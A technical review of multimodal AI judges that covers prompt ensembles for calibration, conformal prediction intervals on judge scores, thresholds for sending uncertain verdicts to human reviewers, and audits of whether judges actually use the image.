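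1. CLIP, a model that represents each image as a list of numbers, processes a set of unlabelled images, and an algorithm groups similar ones into K clusters.
2. Each labelled example gets a degree of membership in every cluster, p(z | x), according to how similar it is to the cluster's centre. The memberships add up to 1.
3. A program learns separate prompt weights for each cluster. Examples count more towards the clusters they resemble.
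4. For a new pair, the method combines the prompts with each cluster's weights and then averages over the clusters.

The last step uses this formula, where w(z, a) is the weight of prompt a in cluster z:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × Σₐ w(z, a) × p(y | x, a)

For example, there might be two clusters, one of photographs and one of drawings, and two prompts, one casting the judge as a photographer and the other as a graphic designer. For a new pair of images, the judge puts the probability that image 1 is better at 0.9 with the photographer prompt and 0.6 with the designer prompt. The pair's membership is 0.75 in the photograph cluster and 0.25 in the drawing cluster.

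| Cluster | Photographer's weight | Designer's weight | Combined probability | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Drawings | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.69 | 0.25 |

The final confidence is 0.75 × 0.84 + 0.25 × 0.69, or about 0.80. A plain average of the two prompts would give 0.75. If the pair had been mostly a drawing, with the memberships reversed, the result would have been 0.73.

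All three ensembles need a probability from each prompt. If a judge's probabilities are not available, a developer would have to use its stated confidences or the share of repeated runs that agree.

### Results on generated images

Slyman and colleagues tested the methods on HPSv2, a set of human choices between images generated from the same prompt. GPT-4o judged 14,400 pairs. With ten prompts and 20 labels, the results were:

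| Method | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random prompt | 0.260 | 0.271 | 66.7% |
| Best single prompt on the 20 labels | 0.127 | 0.152 | 81.2% |
| Plain average | 0.142 | 0.151 | 80.4% |
| Bayesian ensemble | 0.114 | 0.147 | 81.0% |
| Clustered ensemble | 0.091 | 0.135 | 82.0% |

The clustered ensemble also had the lowest maximum calibration error, at 0.189. Accuracy hardly differed among the three ensembles, so they differed mainly in calibration.

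Most of the improvement over a random prompt came from avoiding bad wordings. Using the 20 labels to pick one good prompt raised accuracy by 14.5 percentage points and halved the ECE. That prompt then needs only one call per pair, while the ensembles need ten. The ensembles lowered ECE further, from 0.127 to 0.091, which may be worth the extra calls if a developer relies heavily on the confidence.

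A second test used image pairs from the part of MJ-Bench that tests for demographic bias. Both images in a pair had the same caption but could show people of different ages, genders or backgrounds. Slyman and colleagues argue that an unbiased judge should have no preference between them, so its confidence should be 50%. With ten prompts and 20 labels, the plain average came closest, at 65.6%. The clustered ensemble averaged 70.5%, the Bayesian ensemble 71.5% and the single prompts over 83%.

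The labels in this test may have favoured the plain average, because they came from pairs in which one image was a damaged version of a good one, for example blurred or partly covered. Prompts that produce confident verdicts do well on such easy pairs and so gain weight. The test also rewards low confidence of any kind, so a judge that always gave 50% would get a perfect result. Two images with the same caption can also differ in quality for reasons unrelated to the people in them, and then some preference is justified.

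### Does clustering explain the gain?

In a run with 64 clusters and 200 labels, Slyman and colleagues found that the learned weights made sense. A prompt that cast the judge as a landscape artist received the most weight for pictures of fields and skies. In the main test, however, the number of clusters made almost no difference to the ECE, which was 0.090 with 4 clusters and 0.091 with 64.

The number of labels also made little difference. With ten prompts, the ECE was 0.092 with 5 labels and 0.088 with 50. Five labels are far too few to show which of ten prompts suits each of several clusters. Adding prompts had a larger effect. With 20 labels, the ECE fell from 0.108 with 5 prompts to 0.080 with 20 prompts.

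A difference between the two objectives could explain the gain without any help from the clusters. The clustered ensemble maximises this sum over labelled examples j:

Σⱼ Σ_z p(z | xⱼ) × [ Σₐ w(z, a) × log p(yⱼ | xⱼ, a) − Σₐ w(z, a) × log w(z, a) ]

The entropy term is inside the sum, so it counts once for every label. In the Bayesian ensemble it counts only once, and the labels soon outweigh it. With a single cluster, the formula above would give the two prompts from the earlier example weights of 0.52 and 0.48, compared with 0.80 and 0.20 in the Bayesian ensemble. The method would give less weight to bad prompts but still use every prompt, which may be enough to improve calibration.

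Slyman and colleagues describe their method differently, writing that it becomes the Bayesian ensemble with one cluster and settles on the best prompt for each cluster with unlimited labels. Both would be true if the entropy term counted once per cluster. But then 20 labels spread over 64 clusters would leave most clusters with almost no evidence, so their prompt weights would stay nearly equal and the ECE should approach the plain average's 0.142. The ECE stayed at 0.091, which fits the printed formula better.

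Running the printed objective with one cluster, or assigning images to clusters at random, would test this explanation directly. If the ECE stayed near 0.09, the clusters would be unnecessary. A plain average corrected by temperature scaling with the same 20 labels is much simpler and would also be a useful comparison.

### Training a model to give better confidence

Slyman and colleagues expect their method to work for questions about images too, but they tested it only on generated images and only with GPT-4o. For image-to-text tasks, the closest evidence comes from models that answer questions about images. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains such models to state more accurate confidences. According to *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026), this training lowered ECE from 0.432 to 0.116 in a 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.402 to 0.081 in an 8-billion-parameter one.

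Even after this training, the stated confidence depended little on the quality of the model's reasoning, and least on how well it had described the image. A model could reach a low ECE by learning which kinds of question it usually gets right, without checking whether it has read the particular image correctly. That would be a serious weakness in a judge, because its confidence would not fall when it misread a chart. In a manual review for *VL-Calibration*, the main source of confident wrong answers was visual hallucination, in which the model describes something the image does not show.

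An overall ECE can also hide a bias towards "yes". *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B on yes-or-no questions about what two people discussing maps both understood. When the model saw both maps, its ECE was 0.174 overall, but 0.094 when the correct answer was yes and 0.403 when it was no. Even a calibrated model would show some difference, because its errors need not be spread evenly between the two groups. Still, a judge with this pattern would approve many false claims with high confidence. It is fairer to measure ECE separately for the claims a judge accepts and those it rejects, and a developer could then correct each group on its own.

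*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) used human preferences to train a model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether a generated image was a good match for its prompt. The model kept most of its ability to reason about images, but it predicted preferences less well than a standard reward model.

Developers should also measure calibration again whenever they change judges. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 frontier models on 200 text questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

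### Deciding which verdicts go to people

When a developer accepts the most confident verdicts and sends the rest to people, the share accepted automatically is the coverage. An error-coverage curve shows the error rate among accepted verdicts at each level of coverage. For 1,000 hypothetical verdicts, three points on the curve might be:

| Verdicts accepted | Coverage | Wrong verdicts accepted | Error rate |
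|---|---|---|---|
| 400 most confident | 40% | 12 | 3.0% |
| 700 most confident | 70% | 60 | 8.6% |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 180 | 18.0% |

If people reviewed the least confident 300 and were always right, they would correct 120 of the 180 errors.

The curve depends only on how the judgments rank by confidence, so temperature scaling doesn't change it. Combining prompts can change the ranking. In Slyman and colleagues' test, the clustered ensemble had the lowest error rate at every level of coverage.

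Calibration matters when a developer sets the threshold. Reviewing a verdict is worthwhile if

(1 − confidence) × cost of an error > cost of a review

If an error costs ten times as much as a review, people should check every verdict with a confidence below 0.9. If the judge is overconfident and is right only 70% of the time when it reports 0.95, the developer will accept those verdicts, and their errors will cost three times as much on average as reviewing them would. A bad correction to the judge's confidence can also raise costs. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* set the cost of deferring a verdict at half the cost of an error and accepted verdicts with a confidence of 0.5 or more. Platt scaling fitted on other tasks cut the share of accepted verdicts from 74% to 37% and raised the average cost from 0.507 to 0.728.

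Qi and colleagues tested deferral on a newer judge, GPT-5.4-mini, which gives no token probabilities when it reasons. They estimated its confidence from its written analysis, using signs such as how many steps supported the final verdict and whether its quotations appeared in the source. On three kinds of factual check, sending 17% to 23% of verdicts to people would have caught 71% to 88% of the errors. They chose the threshold that worked best on these data, so results on new data would probably be a little worse. The checks involved only text, and a judge that misreads an image may still write a consistent analysis based on that misreading.

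Deferring only low-confidence verdicts cannot catch errors that a judge makes consistently, as the Claude models did with the video game charts. A developer should also have people check a random sample of the confident verdicts. If the judge's confidence in those verdicts averages 95% but people find 15 errors in a sample of 100, the threshold needs to change.

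## How large is the margin of error on a single score?

In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, published in April 2026, Kumar and colleagues tested three judges on a scale from 1 to 5. The range needed to contain the human score 90% of the time was about three points wide. Using the judges was only slightly better than ignoring them, because a fixed range from 2 to 5 would have contained 89% of the human scores in the same data. For one of the judges, the margin was under one point on captions that several people had rated.

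### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a single score into a prediction interval, a range built to contain the human score at a chosen rate. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, present it as a recipe that works with any model. A simple version for a judge, with a target of 90%, has four steps:

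1. Collect n answers that have both a judge's score and a human score. These are the calibration set.
2. Treat each judge's score as a prediction of the human score and record the size of the error.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. Give each new answer an interval from the judge's score minus q to the judge's score plus q.

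Suppose that a judge has scored 19 answers about charts, with these errors:

| Size of error | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 7 | 8 | 3 | 1 |

The position is 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 2. A new answer that the judge scores 5 gets an interval from 3 to 5, because the scale ends at 5. An answer scored 4 gets 2 to 5. An answer scored 3 gets 1 to 5, which is the whole scale and so gives no information. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses this version of the method for text judges.

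The formula has n + 1 in it to count the new answer. If the new answer is like the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest. For a target of 1 − α, the general guarantee is:

P(human score is inside the interval) ≥ 1 − α

If no two errors are equal, the probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the intervals are not much wider than necessary. A useful 90% interval needs at least nine labelled answers, because with fewer, the required position is beyond the largest error.

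The guarantee's one condition is that the calibration answers and the new answers must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistical pattern. Sheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) state this condition for text judges in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge*. Errors measured on captions therefore cannot guarantee intervals for answers about charts, and errors measured on one model's answers may not carry over to a newer model's.

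Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee holds even if the judge's scores are random noise, though the intervals then become too wide to be useful. The share of human scores inside the intervals (the hit rate) therefore shows only that the method worked. Narrower intervals indicate that the judge's scores are more informative about the human scores.

The guarantee also holds only on average. A method can reach 90% overall with a hit rate of 98% on good answers and 50% on bad ones. The average is also taken over possible calibration sets, so the true hit rate with any one set can differ from 90%. The difference is typically within six or seven points with 19 labelled answers and within about one point with 1,000.

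### Intervals three points wide

Kumar and colleagues used 5,717 answers from the 2024 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, each scored by one annotator. They randomly split the answers into equal calibration and test sets, ten times. In their main method, a small neural network takes the logarithms of the judge's five score-token probabilities and estimates the probability of each human score. The interval covers the scores whose estimated probability meets a threshold, which is determined from the calibration set. Unlike the simple version, this method can give some answers wider intervals than others.

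| Judge | Hit rate | Average width | Average width after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8% | 2.85 | 3.41 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 90.0% | 3.05 | 3.60 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B | 89.1% | 3.13 | 3.70 |

The largest possible width is 4, the distance from 1 to 5. The last column rounds the ends of each interval outward to whole scores, so that 2.2 to 3.9 becomes 2 to 4. Rounding raised the hit rate to 98%. For LLaVA-Critic, 68.8% of the rounded intervals were more than three points wide, which means they ran from 1 to 5 and ruled out no score.

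These intervals are, at best, little better than ones built without a judge. The annotators gave 11.2% of the answers a score of 1, so a fixed interval from 2 to 5 has a hit rate of 88.8%. Widening it to the full scale for one answer in nine, picked at random, raises the hit rate to 90% and the average width to 3.11. LLaVA-Critic's intervals were 0.06 points narrower than that, Gemini's were about 8% narrower, and Phi-4's were slightly wider and had a lower hit rate.

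Other versions of the method did no better. The simple version based on the size of the error gave LLaVA-Critic a width of 3.23, and some more elaborate ones returned nearly the whole scale for every answer. Boosted LCP had a hit rate of only 86.3%, which is too far below 90% to be chance with about 2,860 calibration answers. Kumar and colleagues describe fitting the predictor and measuring its errors on the same half of the data, which may explain the low rate. The guarantee requires separate data for the two steps, because a predictor's errors are smaller on the answers it has learned from.

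The average hit rate also hides a serious weakness on bad answers. For LLaVA-Critic, before rounding, it varied with the human score as follows:

| Human score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 53.0% | 86.9% | 99.7% | 98.2% | 92.4% |

For nearly half of the worst answers, the whole interval was above the human score. The worst answers are the most important for a data filter to catch.

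The width of an interval did not show which scores were wrong either. LLaVA-Critic's intervals averaged 2.98 points wide when its score matched the annotator's and 2.89 when its score was off by four points. A developer who had people review only the answers with the widest intervals would therefore miss many of the worst errors.

### Differences between tasks

When Kumar and colleagues calibrated each of the 14 categories separately, the widths differed considerably. Some examples:

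| Category | LLaVA-Critic | Phi-4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics (AesBench) | 2.08 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 2.43 | 2.51 | 2.40 |
| Text in photographs (TextVQA) | 2.81 | 3.10 | 2.33 |
| Charts (ChartQA) | 3.08 | 3.52 | 2.83 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 3.37 | 3.42 | 3.39 |
| Infographics (InfographicsVQA) | 3.50 | 3.58 | 2.93 |

The paper gives two sets of percentages for how much of the scale the same intervals cover. The abstract's range of about 40% to 70% comes from dividing the widths by 5, the number of possible scores. Part of the main text gives 52% for aesthetics and 88% for infographics, which come from dividing by 4. Dividing by 4 is correct, because an interval from 1 to 5 has a width of 4.

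The three judges put the categories in similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between LLaVA-Critic and Phi-4 and 0.82 between LLaVA-Critic and Gemini. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the width depends mainly on the task and call the results a reliability map. But a narrow interval can also mean that the human scores in a category hardly vary. If the scores follow bell curves and the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with the human ones, then:

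width with the judge / width without it = √(1 − ρ²)

On WIT, a set of images and multilingual text from Wikipedia, LLaVA-Critic's correlation was only 0.164, so by this formula the judge narrowed the intervals by about 1%. The intervals' fairly small width of 2.38 must therefore come almost entirely from the human scores. On aesthetics, where the correlation was 0.402, the judge narrowed the intervals by about 8%. The map thus shows where human scores are easy to guess, which may not be where a judge is reliable.

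The choice of judge mattered more in some categories. On questions about text in photographs, Gemini's correlation was 0.600 and Phi-4's was 0.213, and Gemini's intervals were a quarter narrower.

A developer who judges several kinds of task can compute a separate q for each group, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. Kumar and colleagues sorted the categories into easy, medium and hard by their interval widths in a pilot run. For LLaVA-Critic, separate calibration narrowed the rounded intervals in the easy group from 3.55 to 2.96 points. In the hard group it widened them from 3.63 to 3.78 points and raised the hit rate from 96.7% to 98.2%. The groups must be based on something the developer knows in advance, such as the type of question. The developer can't group new answers by human score, which would fix the low hit rate on bad answers, because those scores aren't known. Each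 group also needs enough labels of its own.

### Narrow intervals from an overconfident judge

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the narrowest intervals overall, despite its extreme overconfidence. This is possible because the network learns from the human scores what each pattern of the judge's probabilities usually means, so conformal prediction does not need those probabilities to be accurate.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that the small probabilities still contain information. Suppose Gemini gives two answers a 5, each with a probability of 0.999. For one answer, most of the remaining 0.001 is on "4", and for the other it is on "1". The network can learn that people tend to score the second answer lower. It can pick up the difference because it works with the logarithms of the probabilities, which are very different for 0.001 and 0.00001.

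A simpler explanation is that Gemini's printed scores also correlated most closely with the human scores. A comparison with intervals built from the printed scores alone would show how much the probabilities add. That comparison matters for newer judges, because many providers no longer disclose the probabilities.

Adding more judges did not help. The average width rose from 2.85 with Gemini alone to 3.14 when the network received the probabilities of all three judges. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to the weaker judges adding noise that the network could not filter out with only about 2,900 calibration answers.

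Asking LLaVA-Critic for an analysis before the score made it less overconfident. The share of answers on which it put more than 99% of its probability on one score fell from 51.4% to 25.6%, and its correlation with the human scores rose from 0.380 to 0.402. On text, asking GPT-4o for an analysis first made it more overconfident.

### Do judges avoid the ends of the scale?

All three judges scored answers that humans had rated bad too high and answers that humans had rated excellent too low. This is the compression towards the middle of the scale described earlier.

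Sorting the same answers by the judge's score gives a different picture:

| Judge | Average human score when the judge gave 1 | Average human score when the judge gave 5 | Share of answers the judge scored 1 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic | 2.1 | 3.9 | 42% |
| Phi-4 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.4 | 4.0 | 62% |

The annotators gave a 1 or a 5 to 34% of the answers, and Gemini gave those scores almost twice as often. Gemini's scores look too moderate when the answers are grouped by human score and too extreme when they are grouped by Gemini's own score. Both patterns are regression to the mean, which appears whenever two imperfectly correlated sets of scores are compared. Of the three models, only Phi-4 used the extremes less often than the annotators did, and it gave a 4 to about half of all answers.

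Noise in the human scores can produce part of this pattern even if the judge is perfect. Some of the answers that an annotator scored 1 deserved a 2 or a 3, and the annotator was unusually harsh or overlooked something. A judge that gives these answers the score they deserve will appear to overscore them. If r is the share of the variation in the annotators' scores that reflects real differences in quality, the expected error of a perfect judge is roughly:

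apparent error = (1 − r) × (average human score − annotator's score)

The average human score here is about 3.43. If r is 0.7, a perfect judge would appear to score 0.73 points too high on answers that humans scored 1, and 0.47 points too low on answers they scored 5. The 0.73 points would account for most of the 0.89 points by which Gemini appeared to overscore the worst answers, but for less than half of LLaVA-Critic's and Phi-4's larger errors.

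The value of 0.7 is an assumption, because each answer has only one human score. Chen and colleagues also had ten annotators review 50 of GPT-4's pairwise judgments. The annotators largely agreed on whether each judgment was correct, but differed when they scored GPT-4's analysis. Having a second annotator score a few hundred answers would give a direct estimate of r, because r equals the correlation between the scores of two equally reliable annotators.

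Noise alone cannot explain any judge's low correlation with the annotators' scores. A perfect judge's scores would correlate with the annotators' at 0.84 if r were 0.7, and at 0.71 even if r were 0.5. Gemini's correlation was 0.459, and the other judges' were lower.

Compressed scores can cluster near the top of the scale instead of the middle. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that text judges inflated their scores this way, which produced many ties. LLaVA-Critic also scored answers about AI-generated pictures too high, by 1.23 points on average.

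Sheng and colleagues propose using the midpoint of the prediction interval as a corrected score. For LLaVA-Critic on the 14 categories, this reduced the average error only from 1.02 to 0.99 points and slightly lowered the correlation with the human scores. When most intervals cover nearly the whole scale, most midpoints are close to 3.

### Better human labels

Kumar and colleagues repeated the test on Polaris, a set of 8,726 captions with scores averaged over several annotators. LLaVA-Critic's intervals were 0.68 points wide, 4.5 times narrower than on the 14 categories, with almost the same hit rate. Its scores had a correlation of 0.906 with the human scores. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to Polaris's well-defined task and cleaner labels.

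Cleaner labels should reduce the margin a great deal. If r is 0.7 and the noise follows a bell curve, even a perfect judge would need intervals about 2.3 points wide to contain a single annotator's score 90% of the time. Much of the three-point margin on the 14 categories could therefore come from the annotators, and improving the judge would not remove that part.

But three other results suggest that labels are not the main reason for the narrow intervals on Polaris. The first is that the set contained many terrible captions, which the judge was very good at recognising. LLaVA-Critic matched 99.6% of the human scores of 1, but no more than 64.2% at any other score. It matched 80.9% overall, so at least 47% of the captions must have had a human score of 1.

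On 924 of the same captions, with the same kind of labels, Phi-4's intervals were 3.60 points wide, compared with 3.13 on the 14 categories. Its correlation with the human scores was only 0.128. The choice of judge therefore made a larger difference on Polaris than the choice of task did in the main test. Unlike Phi-4, LLaVA-Critic was trained to evaluate such outputs.

Sheng and colleagues had GPT-4o mini score text summaries that three people had also rated. With the same conformal method, the intervals were 0.69 points wide for factual consistency and 2.62 for coherence. The summaries, the judge and the number of annotators were the same for both, so averaging the annotators' labels does not by itself make intervals narrow.

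Noisy labels usually make intervals wider than necessary, so the intervals for the 14 categories may be more reliable than their target suggests. In *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022) calibrated an image classifier on single annotators' labels and tested it against the majority vote of about 50 people. The hit rate was about 93%, above the intended 90%. They found the same tendency in ratings of photographs when they calibrated on the average rating from 10 people and tested on the average from about 200.

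The exceptions matter for judging. In simulations by Einbinder and colleagues, the intervals were too narrow when noise pulled the labels towards the middle, and sometimes when it pushed them all in one direction. Annotators who are reluctant to give a 1 would have this effect. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) also shows mathematically that label noise can make the hit rate too high or too low.

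Because the labels are averaged, the interval of 0.68 points is for the average opinion of several people, and one person's score may often fall outside it. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) reports such a case in the diagnosis of skin conditions, where calibrating on experts' combined votes made the hit rate for individual experts' labels 10% too low.

### Can judges rank but not score?

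Kumar and colleagues argue that a judge can put answers in the right order without being able to give them reliable scores. They measure this with the ranking-scoring gap, where ρ is the correlation with human scores, w is the average interval width and K is the number of possible scores:

gap = |ρ| − (1 − w / (K − 1))

The part in brackets is 1 for an interval of zero width and 0 for one that covers the whole scale. A positive gap is supposed to indicate a judge that ranks better than it scores. For LLaVA-Critic:

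| Task | ρ | w | 1 − w/4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts (ChartQA) | 0.507 | 3.08 | 0.230 | 0.28 |
| Wikipedia images (WIT) | 0.164 | 2.38 | 0.405 | −0.24 |
| Captions (Polaris) | 0.906 | 0.68 | 0.830 | 0.08 |

The gap is hard to interpret because it is the difference between two quantities on different scales. A judge with a weak correlation of 0.3 and intervals that cover the whole rating scale has a gap of 0.3, which is higher than the gap for charts. The formula also ignores the sign of the correlation, so a judge that ranked answers backwards would still get credit for ranking. On WIT, the gap was −0.24 for LLaVA-Critic and 0.02 for Phi-4, so it also depends on the judge, although Kumar and colleagues describe it as a property of the task.

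Wide intervals for charts should be expected with a correlation of about 0.5, especially if the human scores vary a lot, so they don't require a special failure of scoring. A correlation of 0.507 was LLaVA-Critic's highest in any of the 14 categories, but by the formula given earlier it narrows the intervals by only 14%. Halving them would take a correlation of 0.87.

Under the bell-curve assumption, a correlation of 0.507 means the judge puts about 67% of randomly chosen pairs in the right order, so it doesn't show that the judge ranks well either. Over all 14 categories, the judges' correlations of 0.303 to 0.459 correspond to 60% to 65% of pairs in the right order.

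Most of these pairs combine answers to different questions, but a developer who wants the best answer has to compare answers to the same question. Suppose one chart is easy to read and another is very hard. A judge that gives every answer about the first chart a 4 and every answer about the second a 2 may correlate well with human scores, even though its scores don't show which of two answers about the same chart is better.

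In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) measured this difference for text. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all answers, close to Gemini's 0.459 on images, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Picking the answer GPT-5 scored highest found the best one 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. This method achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have.

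Ties caused much of the problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, picking the answer with the higher score achieved 21% of the possible improvement, while asking GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly achieved 61%. About 500 of these pairs were easy controls, which raised both figures.

The best evidence that multimodal judges can rank rival answers about charts comes from the 2024 benchmark, in which GPT-4V agreed with people on 84.9% of pairs, excluding ties, and an early Gemini model on 65.8%. Kumar and colleagues recommend pairwise comparison wherever the intervals are wide. That advice is reasonable, but a judge with wide intervals may still do poorly on pairs. Checking this requires human verdicts on rival answers to the same questions.

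## Do judges use the image at all?

Most multimodal judges use the image, but many give it much less weight than the text. In a test of 26 judges, replacing the question with an unrelated one removed nearly all the points an answer could lose, while replacing the image removed about half. When tests change one detail of the image so that a false claim becomes true, judges often keep their verdict. These judges may have ignored the image, misread it, or read it correctly but given it too little weight.

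### Three ways to test a judge

Suppose that a bar in a chart stands at 20 and an answer claims that it stands at 30. A tester can change the image in three ways and see how the judge responds:

- Remove the image, for example by showing a black rectangle instead.
- Swap it for another image.
- Edit it by redrawing the bar at 30, so that the answer becomes correct.

Removing the image is the weakest test of whether a judge uses it, because the judge may react to the image being missing even if it hardly used the content. Without the image, nobody can check the answer, so it is also unclear what score the answer deserves. Swapping in an unrelated image makes the right score clearer, since an answer about a chart is wrong for a photograph of elephants. But a judge can pass this test by recognising the topic of the image, without reading any values from the chart.

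An edit changes only the detail that decides the verdict, so the judge has to read that detail to respond correctly. This test also takes the most work, because the tester must check that the edit makes the claim true and changes nothing else.

Removing the image is still useful for building benchmarks. In *M2-Verify*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a large set of claims about scientific figures and discarded medical claims that a model could verify from the caption alone. This makes it harder for a model to score well on the remaining claims without looking at the figure.

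### Removing and swapping images

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested judges on 1,804 cases based on images from 29 existing benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, people rejected any answerable without the image, and three other models wrote the answers. Each judge scored an answer from 1 to 10, then scored it again after one of nine changes. Each change had about 200 cases.

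Five changes should lower the score: blanking the image, deleting the question, doing both, swapping the question, and swapping the image. The other four should make no difference: adding an accurate description of the image to the question, adding an irrelevant image to a text-only question, retouching or rotating the image, and printing words from the question on it.

Lee and colleagues use one measure for each group. If y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change:

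drop = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

stability = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

The drop is the share of the points above 1 that the answer loses. If a score falls from 9 to 3, the answer loses 6 of a possible 8 points, for a drop of 75%. Some results, in percent:

| Judge | Image blanked | Image swapped | Question swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.2 | 95.5 | 98.2 |
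| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.1 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | 68.0 | 95.9 | 98.7 |
| o3 | 27.6 | 33.7 | 98.6 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 23.8 | 45.2 | 95.8 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.2 | 29.6 | 100.0 |
| Average of all judges | 28.7 | 51.6 | 97.6 |

Every judge detected when the answer did not fit the question, but far fewer lowered the score enough when it did not fit the image. GPT-5.1 would typically take only about two and a half points off an answer it had scored 9 when an unrelated picture replaced the right one. Neither general ability nor size explains the differences between judges, since o3 and GPT-5.1 are strong reasoning models, and the 72-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-Critic had smaller drops than the 7-billion version on both image tests.

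The smallest drops may be no more than noise. The scores GPT-4.1 mini gave fell by 4.9% when the image was blank. When Lee and colleagues only retouched or rotated the image, the scores moved by about 11% of the possible range, counting both rises and falls. If half of that movement was downward, blanking the image lowered scores no more than these edits did. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different cases and some edits could make a correct answer wrong, as when mirroring an image swaps left and right.

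The judges had to give a number even when a case made no sense, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges that could answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini answered "N/A" in 87% of the cases with neither question nor image, so its earlier scores for those cases are weak evidence of how it would behave if it could abstain. But it did so in only 9% of blank-image cases and 4% of swapped-image cases. In the remaining blank-image cases, the drop was 12%, about the same as before.

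Prompting GPT-5 mini to inspect the question, image and answer in turn helped somewhat. Its drop increased from 11% to 37% for blank images and from 18% to 40% for swapped ones, but fell from 99.5% to 85% for swapped questions. It also became slightly less stable under harmless changes. The benchmark covers only pointwise judging, so it does not show whether judges also neglect the image when they compare answers in pairs.

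### Editing the image

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, used the edit test on nine judges. They note an earlier finding that supplying the image raised judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench by less than 5%, but accuracy cannot show whether a particular verdict depends on the image. Their audit, GroundJudge, has four steps:

1. Take an image with a known answer and write a correct explanation of that answer.
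2. Make a copy of the explanation with one false claim about the image.
3. Make two new versions of the image: one edited so that the false claim becomes true, and one re-encoded without any change in content.
4. Have the judge score both explanations with the different images, always with the same prompt.

With the chart from before, the true explanation puts the bar at 20 and the false one puts it at 30. The audit then makes three comparisons:

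| Measure | Comparison | Perfect judge | Judge that ignores the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change after the edit | "30" with the original and the edited chart | 100% | 0% |
| Change after re-encoding | "30" with the original and the re-encoded chart | 0% | 0% |
| Detection rate | "20" and "30", both with the original chart | 100% | 50% at most |

In the first two rows, the percentage is how often the verdict changes. The detection rate is how often the judge scores the true explanation above the false one. If the two explanations are equally plausible as text, a judge that ignores the image can do no better than chance.

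The Verdict Grounding Score combines the first two rows:

grounding score = change after the edit − change after re-encoding

Subtracting the second rate corrects for verdicts that would have changed anyway because the judge is unstable. The score measures whether the judge uses the image, not whether its verdicts are correct, so a judge that reads every image perfectly but always gives the wrong verdict would also score 1.

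### Why a low grounding score can mislead

Suppose a judge reads the original bar as 20 and rejects the claim that it is 30. The tester redraws the bar at 30, but the judge still reads it as 20 and rejects the claim again. Because the verdict hasn't changed, this judge gets the same grounding score as one that never looked at the chart. The two can be distinguished by their detection rates, because only the judge that reads the chart will reliably prefer "20" to "30" on the original.

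Khanbayov and Kurban show that the two measures together give an estimate of how many edits a judge misses. Let r₁ be the share of original images on which the judge reads the relevant detail correctly, and r₂ the share of edited images. Under their assumptions:

- The judge prefers the true explanation exactly when it reads the original correctly, so the detection rate equals r₁. If it reads the bar as 25, it rejects both explanations equally.
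- The judge rejects the false claim on the original image and accepts it on the edited one only if it reads the new value correctly. The change after the edit therefore equals r₂.

The grounding score is then r₂ minus the change after re-encoding, which gives:

missed edits = r₁ − r₂ = detection rate − grounding score − change after re-encoding

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest judge in the audit, the share of missed edits is 0.87 − 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.14. The judge read the relevant detail correctly in about 87% of the original images but only 73% of the edited ones. The grounding score already subtracts the change after re-encoding, so that change cancels out, and missed edits equal the detection rate minus the share of verdicts that changed after the edit, or 0.87 − 0.73.

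The result is a net difference. If a judge misreads 20 edited images that it read correctly before the edit, but correctly reads 6 that it had misread, the formula gives 14 missed edits instead of 20.

### What the audit found

The audit used 100 charts from ChartQA, 104 yes-or-no items from HallusionBench, 16 bar charts from MathVista and 22 maps from ScienceQA. The averages over the four sets were:

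| Judge | Grounding score | Detection rate | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
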